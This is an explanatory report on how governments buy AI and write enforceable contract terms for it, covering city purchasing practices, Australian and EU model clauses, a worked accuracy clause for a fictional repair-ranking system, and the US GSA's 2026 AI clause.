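All these rules depend on somebody holding a tender, or at least asking for a quote. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and concluded that cities acquire most of their AI in other ways. Staff can often buy a cheap subscription on a government payment card without asking anyone. Cities also accept free or donated tools and "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have negotiated. In some cities, the people responsible for AI did not know what their colleagues were using.

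Nineteen interviews cannot show what share of AI cities acquire without a tender, and the sample leaned towards large cities. Still, the explanation is convincing. Cities set spending thresholds on the assumption that small purchases carry little risk, but a free tool that transcribes confidential meetings can do a lot of damage.

When cities did hold a tender, staff often could not judge the replies. A privacy specialist described asking suppliers for a statistical measure of performance without knowing what result would be good enough. Another employee recalled that nobody raised the risk of false answers when the city bought a chatbot. Evaluators like these might well give two very different bids similar safety scores, such as 60 and 70.

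Some suppliers also refused to give cities basic information about their products, calling it proprietary. Cities failed to obtain details such as a system's accuracy for different demographic groups. One IT director whose city required an AI review rejected a supplier for withholding such information. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

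Written disclosures have similar gaps. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public bodies, publishes a form with 23 questions for AI suppliers. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and found that 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Suppliers were much better at explaining what their products were for. Some of the gaps were outside their control, because a firm that builds on another company's model may not know how that company trained it.

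These forms were voluntary and often public, so suppliers might disclose more in a confidential bid with a contract at stake. More precise questions would probably help too. Suppliers can answer "How does your system perform?" with a sales pitch, but it is harder to be vague when asked "How many urgent requests were in your last test, and what share did the system miss?"

*How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari for the Federation of American Scientists, analysed more than 1,000 state contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found little in them about AI risks. It classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as addressing transparency and 2.4% as addressing fairness and accountability. A contract may need only one good clause, so these shares of provisions do not show how many contracts lacked protection.

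Kim and Kesari want states to require a completed fact sheet before awarding or renewing a contract. That would stop suppliers from refusing to fill one in, but they could still give the same empty answers that Kuehnert and colleagues found. The state would also need to reject forms that lack specific results.

Three of the seven cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had set up a separate AI review that could catch tools acquired without a tender, including free and cheap ones. One city built the review into the online system that handled all its purchasing, so staff were confident they would catch any AI system.

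### Whether purchasing can replace regulation

The law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells argues in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments should not rely on procurement to regulate AI. An agency that buys an AI system has a conflict of interest, because it is supposed to protect the public from a system it wants to use. Many agencies also lack the skills to write technical requirements, so they may borrow them from suppliers or from standards that industry helped to write. This would give companies influence over the rules meant to control them. He proposes that an independent authority set binding requirements for public bodies' use of AI.

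The interviews in American cities support much of this, especially the point about skills. Some employees told Johnson and colleagues that they resented having to negotiate for basic conduct, such as openness about how a supplier would use residents' data. They thought such conduct should be a minimum requirement for selling AI.

The usual reply is that a large enough buyer can change the whole market. Bloomberg Government's commentary on the Californian order, *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, argues that AI suppliers cannot afford to lose the state's business and will have to meet its conditions without any new law. The argument is stronger for software because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive. If the housing agency makes the software firm fix how its product ranks gas leaks, private landlords who buy the same product will probably get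 the fix too. NIST's cybersecurity framework is a partial precedent. It began as voluntary guidance for private infrastructure, and procurement rules later extended it to government contractors.

A buyer has more influence over a supplier that needs its business. A small firm that sells mainly to housing agencies will listen to one of them, but a company that sells office software to millions of businesses may not. Several of the cities struggled to turn off AI features that suppliers had added to such software. Smaller buyers can gain influence by joining a cooperative agreement, in which one state negotiates a contract that other governments can use. Kim and Kesari warn that these agreements can tie many governments to the same poor terms, but the lead state could spread good terms in the same way.

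Large buyers may also want different things. The Bloomberg Government commentary says that the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses, and that California's order lets the state's chief information security officer bypass such designations. A supplier could therefore lose one government's business over a restriction on use that another government would accept.

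Governments can reasonably use their purchasing power to improve products they buy in quantity from suppliers that depend on their business. Purchasing power gives them little control over products they rarely buy or suppliers that can do without government contracts, and a new administration can drop purchasing conditions without asking the legislature.

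## Writing contract terms a supplier can be held to

Suppose the firm that sells repair-ranking software wins the housing agency's tender, and the contract contains one sentence on AI safety: "The supplier will follow the Voluntary AI Safety Standard." A year later, the software puts a gas leak near the bottom of the list. The agency would struggle to prove that the firm had broken its promise, because the contract doesn't set out what the software had to achieve.

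### Why a promise to follow a standard is hard to enforce

The standard's fourth guardrail covers testing and monitoring. In the full text from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the organisation that does the testing writes its own acceptance criteria, the results a system must achieve before anyone uses it. The software firm could set a low pass mark, meet it and truthfully report that it had followed the guardrail.

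Much of the guardrail's wording is advice. Organisations "should" test against their criteria and use industry benchmarks "when appropriate". A firm could also comply without regular audits by writing a justification for not having them. A supplier that promises to "follow" advice can argue that it considered the advice and decided against it.

The sentence in the agency's contract has other gaps:

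- **No named system.** A firm with three products could test the two that the agency doesn't use.
- **No right to evidence.** The standard asks developers to share test results with deployers, but lets them protect commercially sensitive information. The firm could put its worst results in that category.
- **No date.** The standard calls for "regular" reviews and gives no deadline for fixing a fault.
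- **No consequence.** The agency would have to rely on general contract law, under which it usually has to prove that the breach caused it a loss. If the gas leak injures a tenant, most of the harm falls on the tenant.

The opposite mistake is to require a promise so absolute that no supplier could keep it. The Australian Government's March 2025 model clauses require suppliers that use AI in their services to check that the AI's outputs are accurate and reliable. *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, a commentary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, points out that a supplier probably cannot guarantee that they are. The supplier can, however, have someone check the outputs so that the work it delivers is accurate. A supplier that signs an impossible promise will either charge for the risk or assume that the buyer will never enforce the promise.

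### Which document applies, and in which version

A contract incorporates a document by reference when it names the document and requires a party to comply with it, without copying out the text. An introductory remark that the supplier "supports" a standard probably creates no duty, because it names the standard without requiring compliance.

The contract also needs to identify the version. Suppose the agency signed in June 2025, four months before the six-practice guidance succeeded the Australian standard. What the firm has to do now depends on a few words:

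| Wording in the contract | Effect after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| "the Voluntary AI Safety Standard published in September 2024" | The ten guardrails still apply, although the government now recommends something else |
| "the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, as updated from time to time" | The parties can argue over whether the guidance is an update or a different document |
| "the Australian Government's AI safety standard" | A court may have to work out which document the parties meant |

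A contractual duty to follow a standard does not automatically end when the publisher withdraws the standard, because the parties made the text a term of their contract. But the publisher may remove the document from its website, so the agency should attach a copy to the contract.

If a contract cites a fixed version of a standard, the supplier knows what it is pricing, but that version may become outdated during a five-year contract. If the contract cites the standard as updated from time to time, the buyer gets improvements automatically, but a standards body that isn't a party to the contract can change the supplier's duties. The better choice depends on the document. King & Wood Mallesons advise agencies to refer to the government's list of banned AI products as updated from time to time, which is sensible because a newly banned product may be an urgent security risk and the supplier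 can easily tell whether a product is on the list. A new edition of a management standard might take a year to put into practice, so the agency could fix the edition, allow a set period for moving to a new one, and keep the last edition in force if the publisher withdraws it.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, written for Australian government buyers, has a workable rule for the cost of new security requirements. The seller can ask for more money if complying causes it material expense, but it must comply while the parties negotiate.

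The template cites the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, but the clause that requires compliance cites the government's AI Technical Standard without a version. A buyer should therefore make sure that the contract's definitions settle which version applies. Sellers must also comply with new laws and policies that apply to the system.

#### When documents conflict

Incorporated documents often conflict with the contract or with each other, so the contract should set an order of precedence. The template puts its standard terms first, then the details the buyer fills in for each purchase, then other schedules, and finally documents incorporated by reference.

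This order helps a buyer whose own terms are stricter than the standard. If the agency writes "every three months" into the contract details and the attached standard requires only "regular" testing, the firm has to test every three months. But a loose error limit in the contract details would override a stricter one that appears only in an attached testing guide. The agency should therefore put its most important numbers in documents near the top of the order.

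The template also covers terms that a supplier tries to add later. Users of cloud software often have to click "I agree" to continue, and the terms they accept may disclaim responsibility for wrong answers. Clause 4.4 makes those terms unenforceable. Extra terms apply only if the buyer agrees to them in writing and they appear in a particular part of the contract details. An optional clause applies the same rule to the supplier's licence agreements and notices. Without such a rule, the supplier could argue that a repairs clerk who clicked "I agree" to open the day's requests had accepted a new disclaimer.

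### Australia's contract template

The template contains two sets of AI clauses, and the buyer keeps one and deletes the other. The first is for off-the-shelf systems that the buyer will adjust and monitor itself. The second is for systems that the seller builds, or off-the-shelf systems that the seller adapts and monitors. The buyer also decides whether to keep clauses labelled "Optional". The table shows how this works in the first set.

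| Subject | Standard text | Optional text |
|---|---|---|
| **Banned systems** | The seller must keep them out of the product and its supply chain | None |
| **Underlying model** | The seller may use only a model that the buyer has approved | None |
| **Incidents** | The seller must report a known or suspected AI incident or hazard immediately | A duty to report incorrect outputs, unexpected behaviour or breaches of law |
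| **Stopping the system** | The buyer can stop it at once, and the seller must stop it after an incident | None |
| **Human oversight** | People can monitor the system, and the seller's staff understand its limits | Guidance for the buyer's own staff |
| **Testing** | The seller tests and monitors in line with the AI Technical Standard and best industry practice | A completion date, acceptance criteria and a right to terminate |
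| **Logging** | The system records its decisions and outputs automatically | A duty to keep other records that the buyer specifies |
| **Management system** | None | Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 |

The Digital Transformation Agency labels some clauses optional because they add detail that a buyer may not need, or suit only certain purchases. But if a buyer deletes all the optional text, the seller must test its product but doesn't have to pass the tests. The seller would also have to report wrong rankings only if they amounted to an incident or hazard. Suppliers will probably ask buyers to drop the optional clauses first, since it is hard to insist that a clause is essential when it is marked optional in the government's own template. A buyer should decide which optional clauses it needs before negotiations start.

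The housing agency should keep the duty to report incorrect outputs but limit it. Every AI system makes some mistakes, and a duty to report each one immediately would overwhelm the agency with notices. The agency could ask for an immediate report of any missed emergency and a monthly count of the other mistakes.

#### Changes to the underlying model

The ban on certain systems applies whichever set of clauses the buyer chooses. It covers products from DeepSeek and the Russian security firm Kaspersky, and can be extended to others. A seller that finds a banned system in use must tell the buyer immediately and remove it.

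The buyer can also set requirements for the underlying model, including its country of origin, its owner and where it stores and processes data, and the seller needs approval for any change that would break them. A new version of the same model, from the same company and data centre, would meet all three requirements but could be worse at recognising gas leaks. The buyer should specify the model's version or set a level of performance that any version has to reach.

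A separate clause partly covers this gap by requiring 90 days' notice of changes to the service, including new settings and retraining, with details of any effect on performance. The changed service has to go through acceptance testing again. But the clause also applies to error corrections, while another clause requires the seller to repair faults within a few days. If the seller finds that its product mishandles reports of gas leaks, the agency will not want to wait 90 days for the fix. The agency should add an exception for urgent repairs.

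#### The power to stop the system

Under the off-the-shelf clauses, the system must have a "circuit breaker" that the buyer can operate or tell the seller to operate. The seller must also stop the system immediately after learning of an incident or hazard. Stopping it immediately could be dangerous if the agency has nobody ready to sort requests by hand on a winter night.

The clauses for custom systems make an exception for a seller that reasonably believes stopping would cause worse and irreversible harm, which must instead contact the buyer to agree what to do. But in those clauses the seller's duty to stop after an incident is optional. The agency could combine the two sets by keeping the duty to stop, adding the exception and specifying who will sort requests while the software is off.

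#### Oversight, testing and logs

The custom set requires the seller to give the buyer's staff enough guidance to interpret the system's output and overrule it. The seller must also warn them about relying on it too much. In the off-the-shelf set, most of this guidance is optional and the warning is missing. An agency that buys a finished product therefore gets less help by default, although its staff are just as likely to trust a ranking that looks certain.

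The standard testing clause requires tests that identify outputs which may cause harm or involve bias, but it doesn't limit how many such outputs there can be. A firm could test its software, find that it misses a fifth of emergencies, record this and still comply. The buyer might still argue that the software was unfit for its purpose, but it would be easier to show that the software had failed to meet a figure set in the contract.

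The template does suggest numbers for availability: the service should work 99.5% of the time each month, and the seller should respond to a major failure within an hour and resolve it within three hours. These targets don't cover accuracy, so software could meet them even if it were almost always wrong about gas leaks.

The seller has to keep the automatic logs and give the buyer access to them during the contract. The buyer should also ask for a copy when the contract ends, because a dispute about a missed gas leak may begin later.

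#### The ISO/IEC 42001 clause

A buyer that keeps this clause can require the seller to run a management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001, to make its staff follow that system, and to provide evidence within ten business days of a request. The clause does not require a certificate. The Digital Transformation Agency considers the clause more suitable for lower-risk projects, because the system is not specific to the project and the buyer does not approve it.

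For complex, higher-risk projects, the template has longer clauses under which the seller writes a risk management system for the product and the buyer approves it. According to the template, the seller may charge more for this. For software that decides which tenants wait, the longer version is probably worth paying for if the agency has someone able to judge what the seller submits.

#### A drafting fault

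Several off-the-shelf clauses refer to clauses in the custom set, a set the buyer has to delete. For example, the clause that lets the buyer approve or reject a new model applies to requests "under clause 44.3.1.b or clause 44.3.3", and neither would still be in the contract. A court would probably work out what the parties meant, but the buyer can avoid a dispute by correcting the numbers before signing.

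#### Differences from the March 2025 clauses

The March 2025 model clauses were extra terms for buyers to insert into another agreement. According to AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), an update from the government's legal service, they covered suppliers using AI in their own work, such as a consultant drafting a report, and suppliers building an AI system for the buyer. Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* noted that clauses for software with built-in AI were still to come.

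The template covers such software when the seller provides it as a cloud service. It is a complete contract, with its own terms on price, liability and termination, but like the March clauses it isn't compulsory. It doesn't cover consultancy, so a buyer hiring a consultant would still need those clauses.

Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, found the March clauses closely aligned with the ten guardrails, but objected that they neglected the buyer's part in using AI safely. A supplier can't easily guarantee the quality of the output if the buyer controls the input data. The template's clauses for off-the-shelf products partly address this by releasing the supplier from several duties to the extent that the buyer caused the problem. That is fair, but it gives the supplier an obvious defence if the buyer has changed any settings.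 The buyer should therefore record the settings when it accepts the product and log every later change.

### The EU model clauses and their blank annexes

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* consist of a full version for uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, a light version for other uses, and a commentary. Like the March 2025 Australian clauses, they are an attachment to a contract, not a complete contract. They are a working document, and public buyers can choose whether to use them.

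According to a comparison by the Oregon State Bar, the full and light versions both cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Only the full version requires a quality management system, an assessment of the product before delivery and cooperation with audits. The light version is stricter in requiring the supplier to help explain individual decisions and assess the effects on people's rights, which are optional in the full version. A buyer that starts from the light version may not notice what it lacks, so an agency with a risky use should start from the full version and delete what it doesn't need.

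The commentary describes the clauses as a way to anticipate the AI Act until it applies fully. Because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027, buyers will depend on the clauses for longer than their drafters expected.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) has eight annexes, two of which are already detailed. The annex on technical documentation requires signed and dated test reports, and accuracy figures for particular groups of people. The annex on instructions for use requires a description of the system's limitations and foreseeable risks. The parties have to supply the content for most of the others, including the system's purpose, its data and the measures for transparency and human oversight. Annex G, on accuracy, consists of a heading and one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of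 accuracy."

If nobody fills in that annex, the supplier largely judges its own work. It must test the system before delivery against thresholds "appropriate" to the purpose, but the clauses don't set those thresholds. The supplier also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and assesses whether the system complies.

Sanchez-Graells calls the clause on accuracy and security "an empty shell" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He made a similar criticism of the 2023 version and found that little had changed. He expects buyers to fill in the blanks by pointing to technical standards, negotiating with the supplier or asking bidders to propose their own limits. All three are open to his objection that industry ends up shaping its own rules. He argues that the few buyers with enough expertise to write good annexes could have managed without the model clauses,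 while the others may wrongly believe the clauses have solved the problem.

His criticism is right about accuracy but too harsh on some of the other clauses. The human oversight clause, for instance, requires that staff be able to override an output and halt the system, which is definite enough to check. The Commission could not have set a single accuracy level to suit both repair requests and medical scans, but it could have offered worked examples. Sanchez-Graells calls for a library of developed options for each annex, which a housing agency could use. The agency could also write a reasonable accuracy requirement without much technical knowledge, because its staff already know which mistakes are dangerous.

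### Turning the testing guardrail into a contract term

The fourth guardrail is a good starting point for the agency because it asks for acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable", each with a threshold and linked to a possible harm. Here, the harm is a delayed response to an emergency that the software treated as routine. The guardrail also advises the buyer to clarify who is responsible for monitoring and, if that is the supplier, to put an agreement in place.

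Suppose the product is called RepairRank and places the requests it considers urgent in a same-day queue. All the figures in this example are invented. The agency's first draft reads:

> The Supplier must test RepairRank every three months on at least 300 repair requests, and RepairRank must classify at least 95% of them correctly. The Supplier must send the Buyer the results within 10 business days. If the result is below 95%, the Supplier must correct the fault within 30 days or refund 5% of the quarterly fee.

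This is far better than a promise to follow the standard. It names a system, a test, a pass mark, a frequency, evidence, a deadline and a remedy. Yet the firm could comply with software that never recognises an emergency. If 12 of the 300 requests are urgent and RepairRank calls all 300 routine, it is right about the other 288:

288 ÷ 300 = 96%

The agency should instead measure the share of urgent requests that the software misses. It also has to limit false alarms, or the firm could pass by putting every request in the same-day queue.

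The remedy is also weak because the firm can pay the refund instead of fixing the fault. If the quarterly fee is $50,000, the refund is $2,500. A $40,000 repair would cost as much as 16 refunds, or four years of failed tests, so the firm might prefer to keep paying refunds.

The draft leaves several other ways to pass without making the software safer:

| What the firm could do | Repair to the wording |
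|---|---|
| Choose easy requests, or ones it used to develop the product | The agency picks requests that the firm has not seen |
| Test a special version of the software | The test covers the version that staff use, including its model and settings |
| Pass in March and switch models in April | The firm must also pass before each change |
| Repeat the test until it gets a lucky result | The firm gets one repeat, on new requests |
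| Submit a "correction" that doesn't work | The deadline is for passing a new test |

A low overall miss rate can also hide a high one within a particular group of requests. Suppose the new test has 200 urgent requests and allows four misses. If only 20 of the requests are in poor English, RepairRank could miss four of those, or one in five, and still pass. If 100 are in poor English, it could miss at most one in 25 of them and pass.

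The repaired term reads:

1. **System.** This clause applies to the version of RepairRank that the Buyer's staff use, including its underlying AI model, settings and instructions.
2. **Test.** The Buyer will select 1,000 repair requests that the Supplier has not seen. Two experienced repair staff will agree beforehand which are urgent. The set will contain 200 urgent requests, at least 100 of them in poor English.
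3. **Pass mark.** RepairRank must place at least 196 of the urgent requests in the same-day queue, and no more than 80 of the other 800.
4. **Frequency.** The parties will run the test every three months and before the Supplier changes any part of the system. The Supplier must not release a version that fails.
5. **Evidence.** Within five business days of each test, the Supplier must send a signed report that identifies the version, gives the result for every request and explains each missed emergency.
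6. **Correction.** If the version in use fails, the parties will repeat the test once with new requests. If it fails again, the Supplier must provide a version that passes a further test within 20 business days.
7. **Remedy.** After the second failure, the Buyer owes no fee for RepairRank until it passes. If the Supplier misses the deadline in item 6, the Buyer may end the contract and recover the reasonable extra cost of a replacement. These rights add to any others the Buyer has.
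8. **Monitoring.** Each week the Buyer will read 100 randomly chosen requests that RepairRank left out of the same-day queue. The Supplier must explain any missed emergency within three business days of hearing about it.

#### Why the test needs 200 urgent requests

A small test can't reliably separate good software from bad. With 30 urgent requests, a limit of 2% allows no misses at all. Software that misses 5% of emergencies over the long run would still pass 21% of the time, while software that misses only 1% would fail 26% of the time. The larger test does much better, assuming that each miss is independent of the others:

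| Emergencies missed over the long run | Chance of passing one test of 200 | Chance of failing both the test and the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 3% | 95% |

The repeat test protects the firm from bad luck. Without it, software that misses only 1% of emergencies would have about a 19% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests, and the firm would have to raise its price to cover that risk. The repeat test does little to help software that misses 5% of emergencies.

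The weekly check is meant to catch sudden faults, which could go undetected for weeks if the software were tested only every three months. Suppose 4% of all requests are urgent and the software wrongly puts 10% of routine ones in the same-day queue. If it misses 2% of urgent requests, staff reading 100 requests a week from outside that queue would find a missed one about every 11 weeks. If the software suddenly began missing half of the urgent requests, staff would find about two a week.

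#### Fitting the term into the contract

An agency using the Australian template could put the pass mark in Item 36 of the contract details, which sets service levels. The contract details take precedence over any incorporated standard, so the firm couldn't rely on vaguer wording in the attached guardrails. The template's price reductions for poor service apply only if the agency fills in Item 36. The template describes these reductions as reflecting a lower level of service, and the agency should describe its suspended fee the same way, because courts can refuse to enforce a payment term that merely punishes.

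The agency could still incorporate the ten guardrails to cover matters its own clause leaves out, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems. It would need to specify which guardrails apply to the firm, because many of them are written for the organisation using the AI.

The revised term mainly burdens the agency, which needs a new set of urgent requests for every test. If 4% of requests are urgent, finding 200 means searching through about 5,000. A large landlord may have enough records, while a small one could share requests with other agencies or ask repair staff to write realistic examples from past emergencies. An agency that can gather only 50 urgent requests should treat a bad result as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for ending the contract.

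## Getting suppliers to accept the terms and pass them down the supply chain

The housing agency's test of RepairRank isn't binding until the software firm agrees to it in a contract. Even then, the firm depends on the company that trained the underlying model, which has made no commitments to the agency. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that federal agencies can buy from, ran into both problems in 2026 while writing a clause for AI purchases. It issued the clause, 552.239-7001 of its purchasing rules, in September after two drafts and months of complaints.

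### From a broad draft to a narrower clause

GSA released its first draft on 6 March. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the clause would have gone into every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Suppliers would have had to:

- give the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted
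- use only American AI, without any component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled
- make commercial efforts to keep the system truthful, neutral and free of "ideological dogmas"
- keep government data out of model training
- answer for every "service provider", meaning any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI without being a party to the contract.

The duty to answer for service providers would have made a firm like RepairRank's maker responsible for the model developer's conduct, even if the developer had not agreed to anything.

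GSA soon postponed the clause and gave suppliers until 3 April to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, warned in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the clause's burdens could drive suppliers out of the government market.

GSA conceded several points in its second draft of 17 June. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA dropped the licence for any lawful purpose, replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models, and limited the clause to large language models that process government data. GSA also agreed to give suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a failure before ending a contract for cause.

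The June draft, however, had more elaborate supply-chain terms. It defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own duties, which the main contractor had to impose. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out that these duties would apply to companies that might not be party to the main contract.

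GSA received more than 75 comments by its August deadline, many of them about who should be responsible for someone else's model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which sells a platform for running other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to rules for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Nvidia, by contrast, objected that the draft put duties on companies that publish a model but never see any government data.

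If GSA had accepted both objections in full, a buyer using a published model on someone else's platform would have had nobody to hold responsible. Nvidia offered a solution: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted it.

GSA published the final clause on 28 September, and its buyers had to use it in new tenders from 19 October. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November.

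| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases covered** | All AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Products in which a language model is a material feature and takes in or produces government data |
| **Foreign AI** | Banned | Preference for American models | Preference for American systems, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
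| **Neutrality** | Commercial efforts to follow listed principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| **Other companies in the chain** | The contractor answers for all service providers | Separate duties for four roles | Duties for subcontractors that do certain AI work and handle government data |
| **Suspending use** | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

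GSA gave way on some terms but kept or broadened others. Suppliers had complained that the clause would override their standard commercial terms, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it still does. The right to suspend a model became broader. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause now expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, although the June draft had exempted common commercial products such as word processors.

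GSA also defined "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. For example, if an agency suddenly asked a chatbot hundreds of questions about one company, a log of the traffic could reveal an investigation even if it didn't include the questions. The June draft had relied on the phrase without defining it, which an essay in Lawfare criticized.

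### Mostly a data protection clause

The final clause sets several deadlines for telling the government about a problem or a change. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of them, and FedScoop reports the seven-day rule.

| What happens | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| The contractor plans a material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days before |
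| The model's provider announces that it will withdraw the model | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
| A material change increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes performance worse | Within 7 calendar days |
| The contractor learns that somebody has materially violated the clause | Within 72 hours |
| An incident may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until the contractor resolves it |

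After a data incident, the contractor must also preserve the evidence for 90 days.

Several of the clause's terms concern safety. The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and it can stop using the model at any time. The supplier has to provide "commercially reasonable means" for people to oversee the system and intervene. A system that works in several steps must also make available a summary of the steps it recorded. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, this requirement does not cover the model's internal reasoning.

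But most of the detailed duties are about data: who owns it, where the supplier may store it, who may see it, and how the supplier returns and deletes it. The supplier can't use it to train models unless the contract expressly allows this. The summaries of the clause describe no minimum accuracy and no test that a product must pass before staff use it.

Suppose the housing agency bought RepairRank under this clause and the software put a gas leak near the bottom of the list. If nobody had changed the software and no data had leaked, the firm would probably not have to report the error. The agency could suspend RepairRank, but it would need its own contract term with a pass mark for missed emergencies to show that the firm had broken a promise about them.

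Privacy and civil liberties groups still saw the final text as an improvement. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the data protections and the firmer right to suspend a model, since AI tools "can often behave in unexpected ways". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could use the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a vague phrase, to reject a supplier whose model they disliked. Suppliers cannot prepare for this test as they could for a test of missed gas leaks, because its subject depends on who is in office.

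### How the clause uses the NIST framework

GSA's final clause defines whose work it covers using four categories of task from an appendix to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework: design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The June draft had used four roles, which was awkward because one company often plays several of them. The main contractor must pass the relevant duties on to any subcontractor that performs any of the four tasks and also handles government data.

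The clause covers the model developer if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it then receives the tenants' repair requests. The clause does not cover a designer who drew RepairRank's screens but never saw a request.

GSA borrows only vocabulary from the NIST framework. The clause can cover a company that has never read the framework, and the definition doesn't require a covered company to follow NIST's advice on measuring or managing risk. NIST's appendix also lists testing and impact assessment as separate tasks, but neither is among GSA's four categories. An outside laboratory that only tested RepairRank might therefore argue that the clause did not apply to it, even if it used real tenant requests in its tests.

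According to Mondaq's account, the final clause still mentions the four roles from June but no longer defines them, and GSA may or may not issue new companion clauses for them.

### Why an integrator may promise what it cannot deliver

A flow-down clause requires the software firm to impose the agency's terms on its own suppliers, including the model developer. This works well if the developer agrees, but the developer holds much of the information and control the agency cares about.

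| | Model developer | Software firm | Housing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knows** | How it trained and tested the model, and when it plans to change it | How RepairRank uses the model, and what other customers have complained about | Which requests turned out to be emergencies |
| **Controls** | The model, its built-in safeguards and its withdrawal date | The choice of model, the instructions to it and RepairRank's releases | RepairRank's settings, and whether staff can overrule it |
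| **Has a contract with** | The software firm | Both of the others | The software firm |

If the developer gives its customers two weeks' notice that it will withdraw the model, the software firm can't give the agency 30 days' notice. (The figures in this part are invented.) GSA's clause sensibly lets the firm pass on the news within five business days and requires its best efforts to provide access to the successor model. But if the firm uses all five days, the agency has one week left to test the replacement on 1,000 repair requests. The agency would do better to ask bidders how much notice their developer has promised them, and to reject those promised too little.

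A supplier in the middle of the chain can also owe more than it can recover from the supplier below it. Suppose a leak at the developer costs the agency $200,000, and the agency claims this from the software firm. The developer's standard terms limit its liability to a year's fees, which are $30,000. The software firm must pay the other $170,000 itself, and if it goes bankrupt, the agency bears most of the loss.

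The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors should be responsible only for what they control. It said an integrator usually can't guarantee that a model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reading users' content, or force the developer to disclose how the model reached an answer. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, also doubted that service providers could comply.

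An integrator that has no control over the developer may sign anyway, because if it admits this, it could lose the sale to a bidder that promises to meet every term. It may also judge that the agency will never find out.

Integrators should still be responsible for some things they don't directly control. The software firm chose the model and can replace it. It can test whether RepairRank recognises gas leaks without knowing how the developer trained the model, so it can fairly promise a result and pay if RepairRank falls short. But the firm can't see whether the developer's staff are reading tenants' requests, so its promise that they aren't is worth little unless the developer has made the same promise.

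Under GSA's final clause, the main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but need only make "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and it can use their written statements and existing security approvals to show compliance. An agency buying software that relies on another company's AI could go further and ask to see the AI developer's terms before signing. If those terms don't match what the software firm is offering, the agency could ask the developer for a short direct agreement covering the few promises that only the developer can keep, such as reporting incidents and not training on tenants' data.

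### Open-weight models

Sometimes there is no developer to sign the terms. Anybody can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so the software firm could put one on its own servers without ever contacting the company that trained it.

One of the main complaints about the June draft was that its flow-down duties did not suit open models. Nvidia told GSA that publishers of open models could not meet these duties, so the draft would shut their models out of government contracts. PSC (2026), which represents firms that sell services to the government, called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted an exemption for developers that do not host models.

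They had a strong case on data protection, because a publisher that never receives tenants' requests can't leak them or train on them. The final clause reflects this by covering only subcontractors that handle government data.

GSA kept stricter rules on foreign control. It distinguishes open-weight models from "fully open" ones, whose code and training data are also public. Contractors don't have to pass on the rules about foreign ownership and control for fully open models or open-source components, but open-weight models get no such exception. The practical effect is unclear, because the flow-down rules don't cover publishers that never handle government data. It would probably matter for a company that hosts a foreign open-weight model on the software firm's behalf. The distinction is reasonable, since outsiders can't inspect a model's training data from its weights alone.

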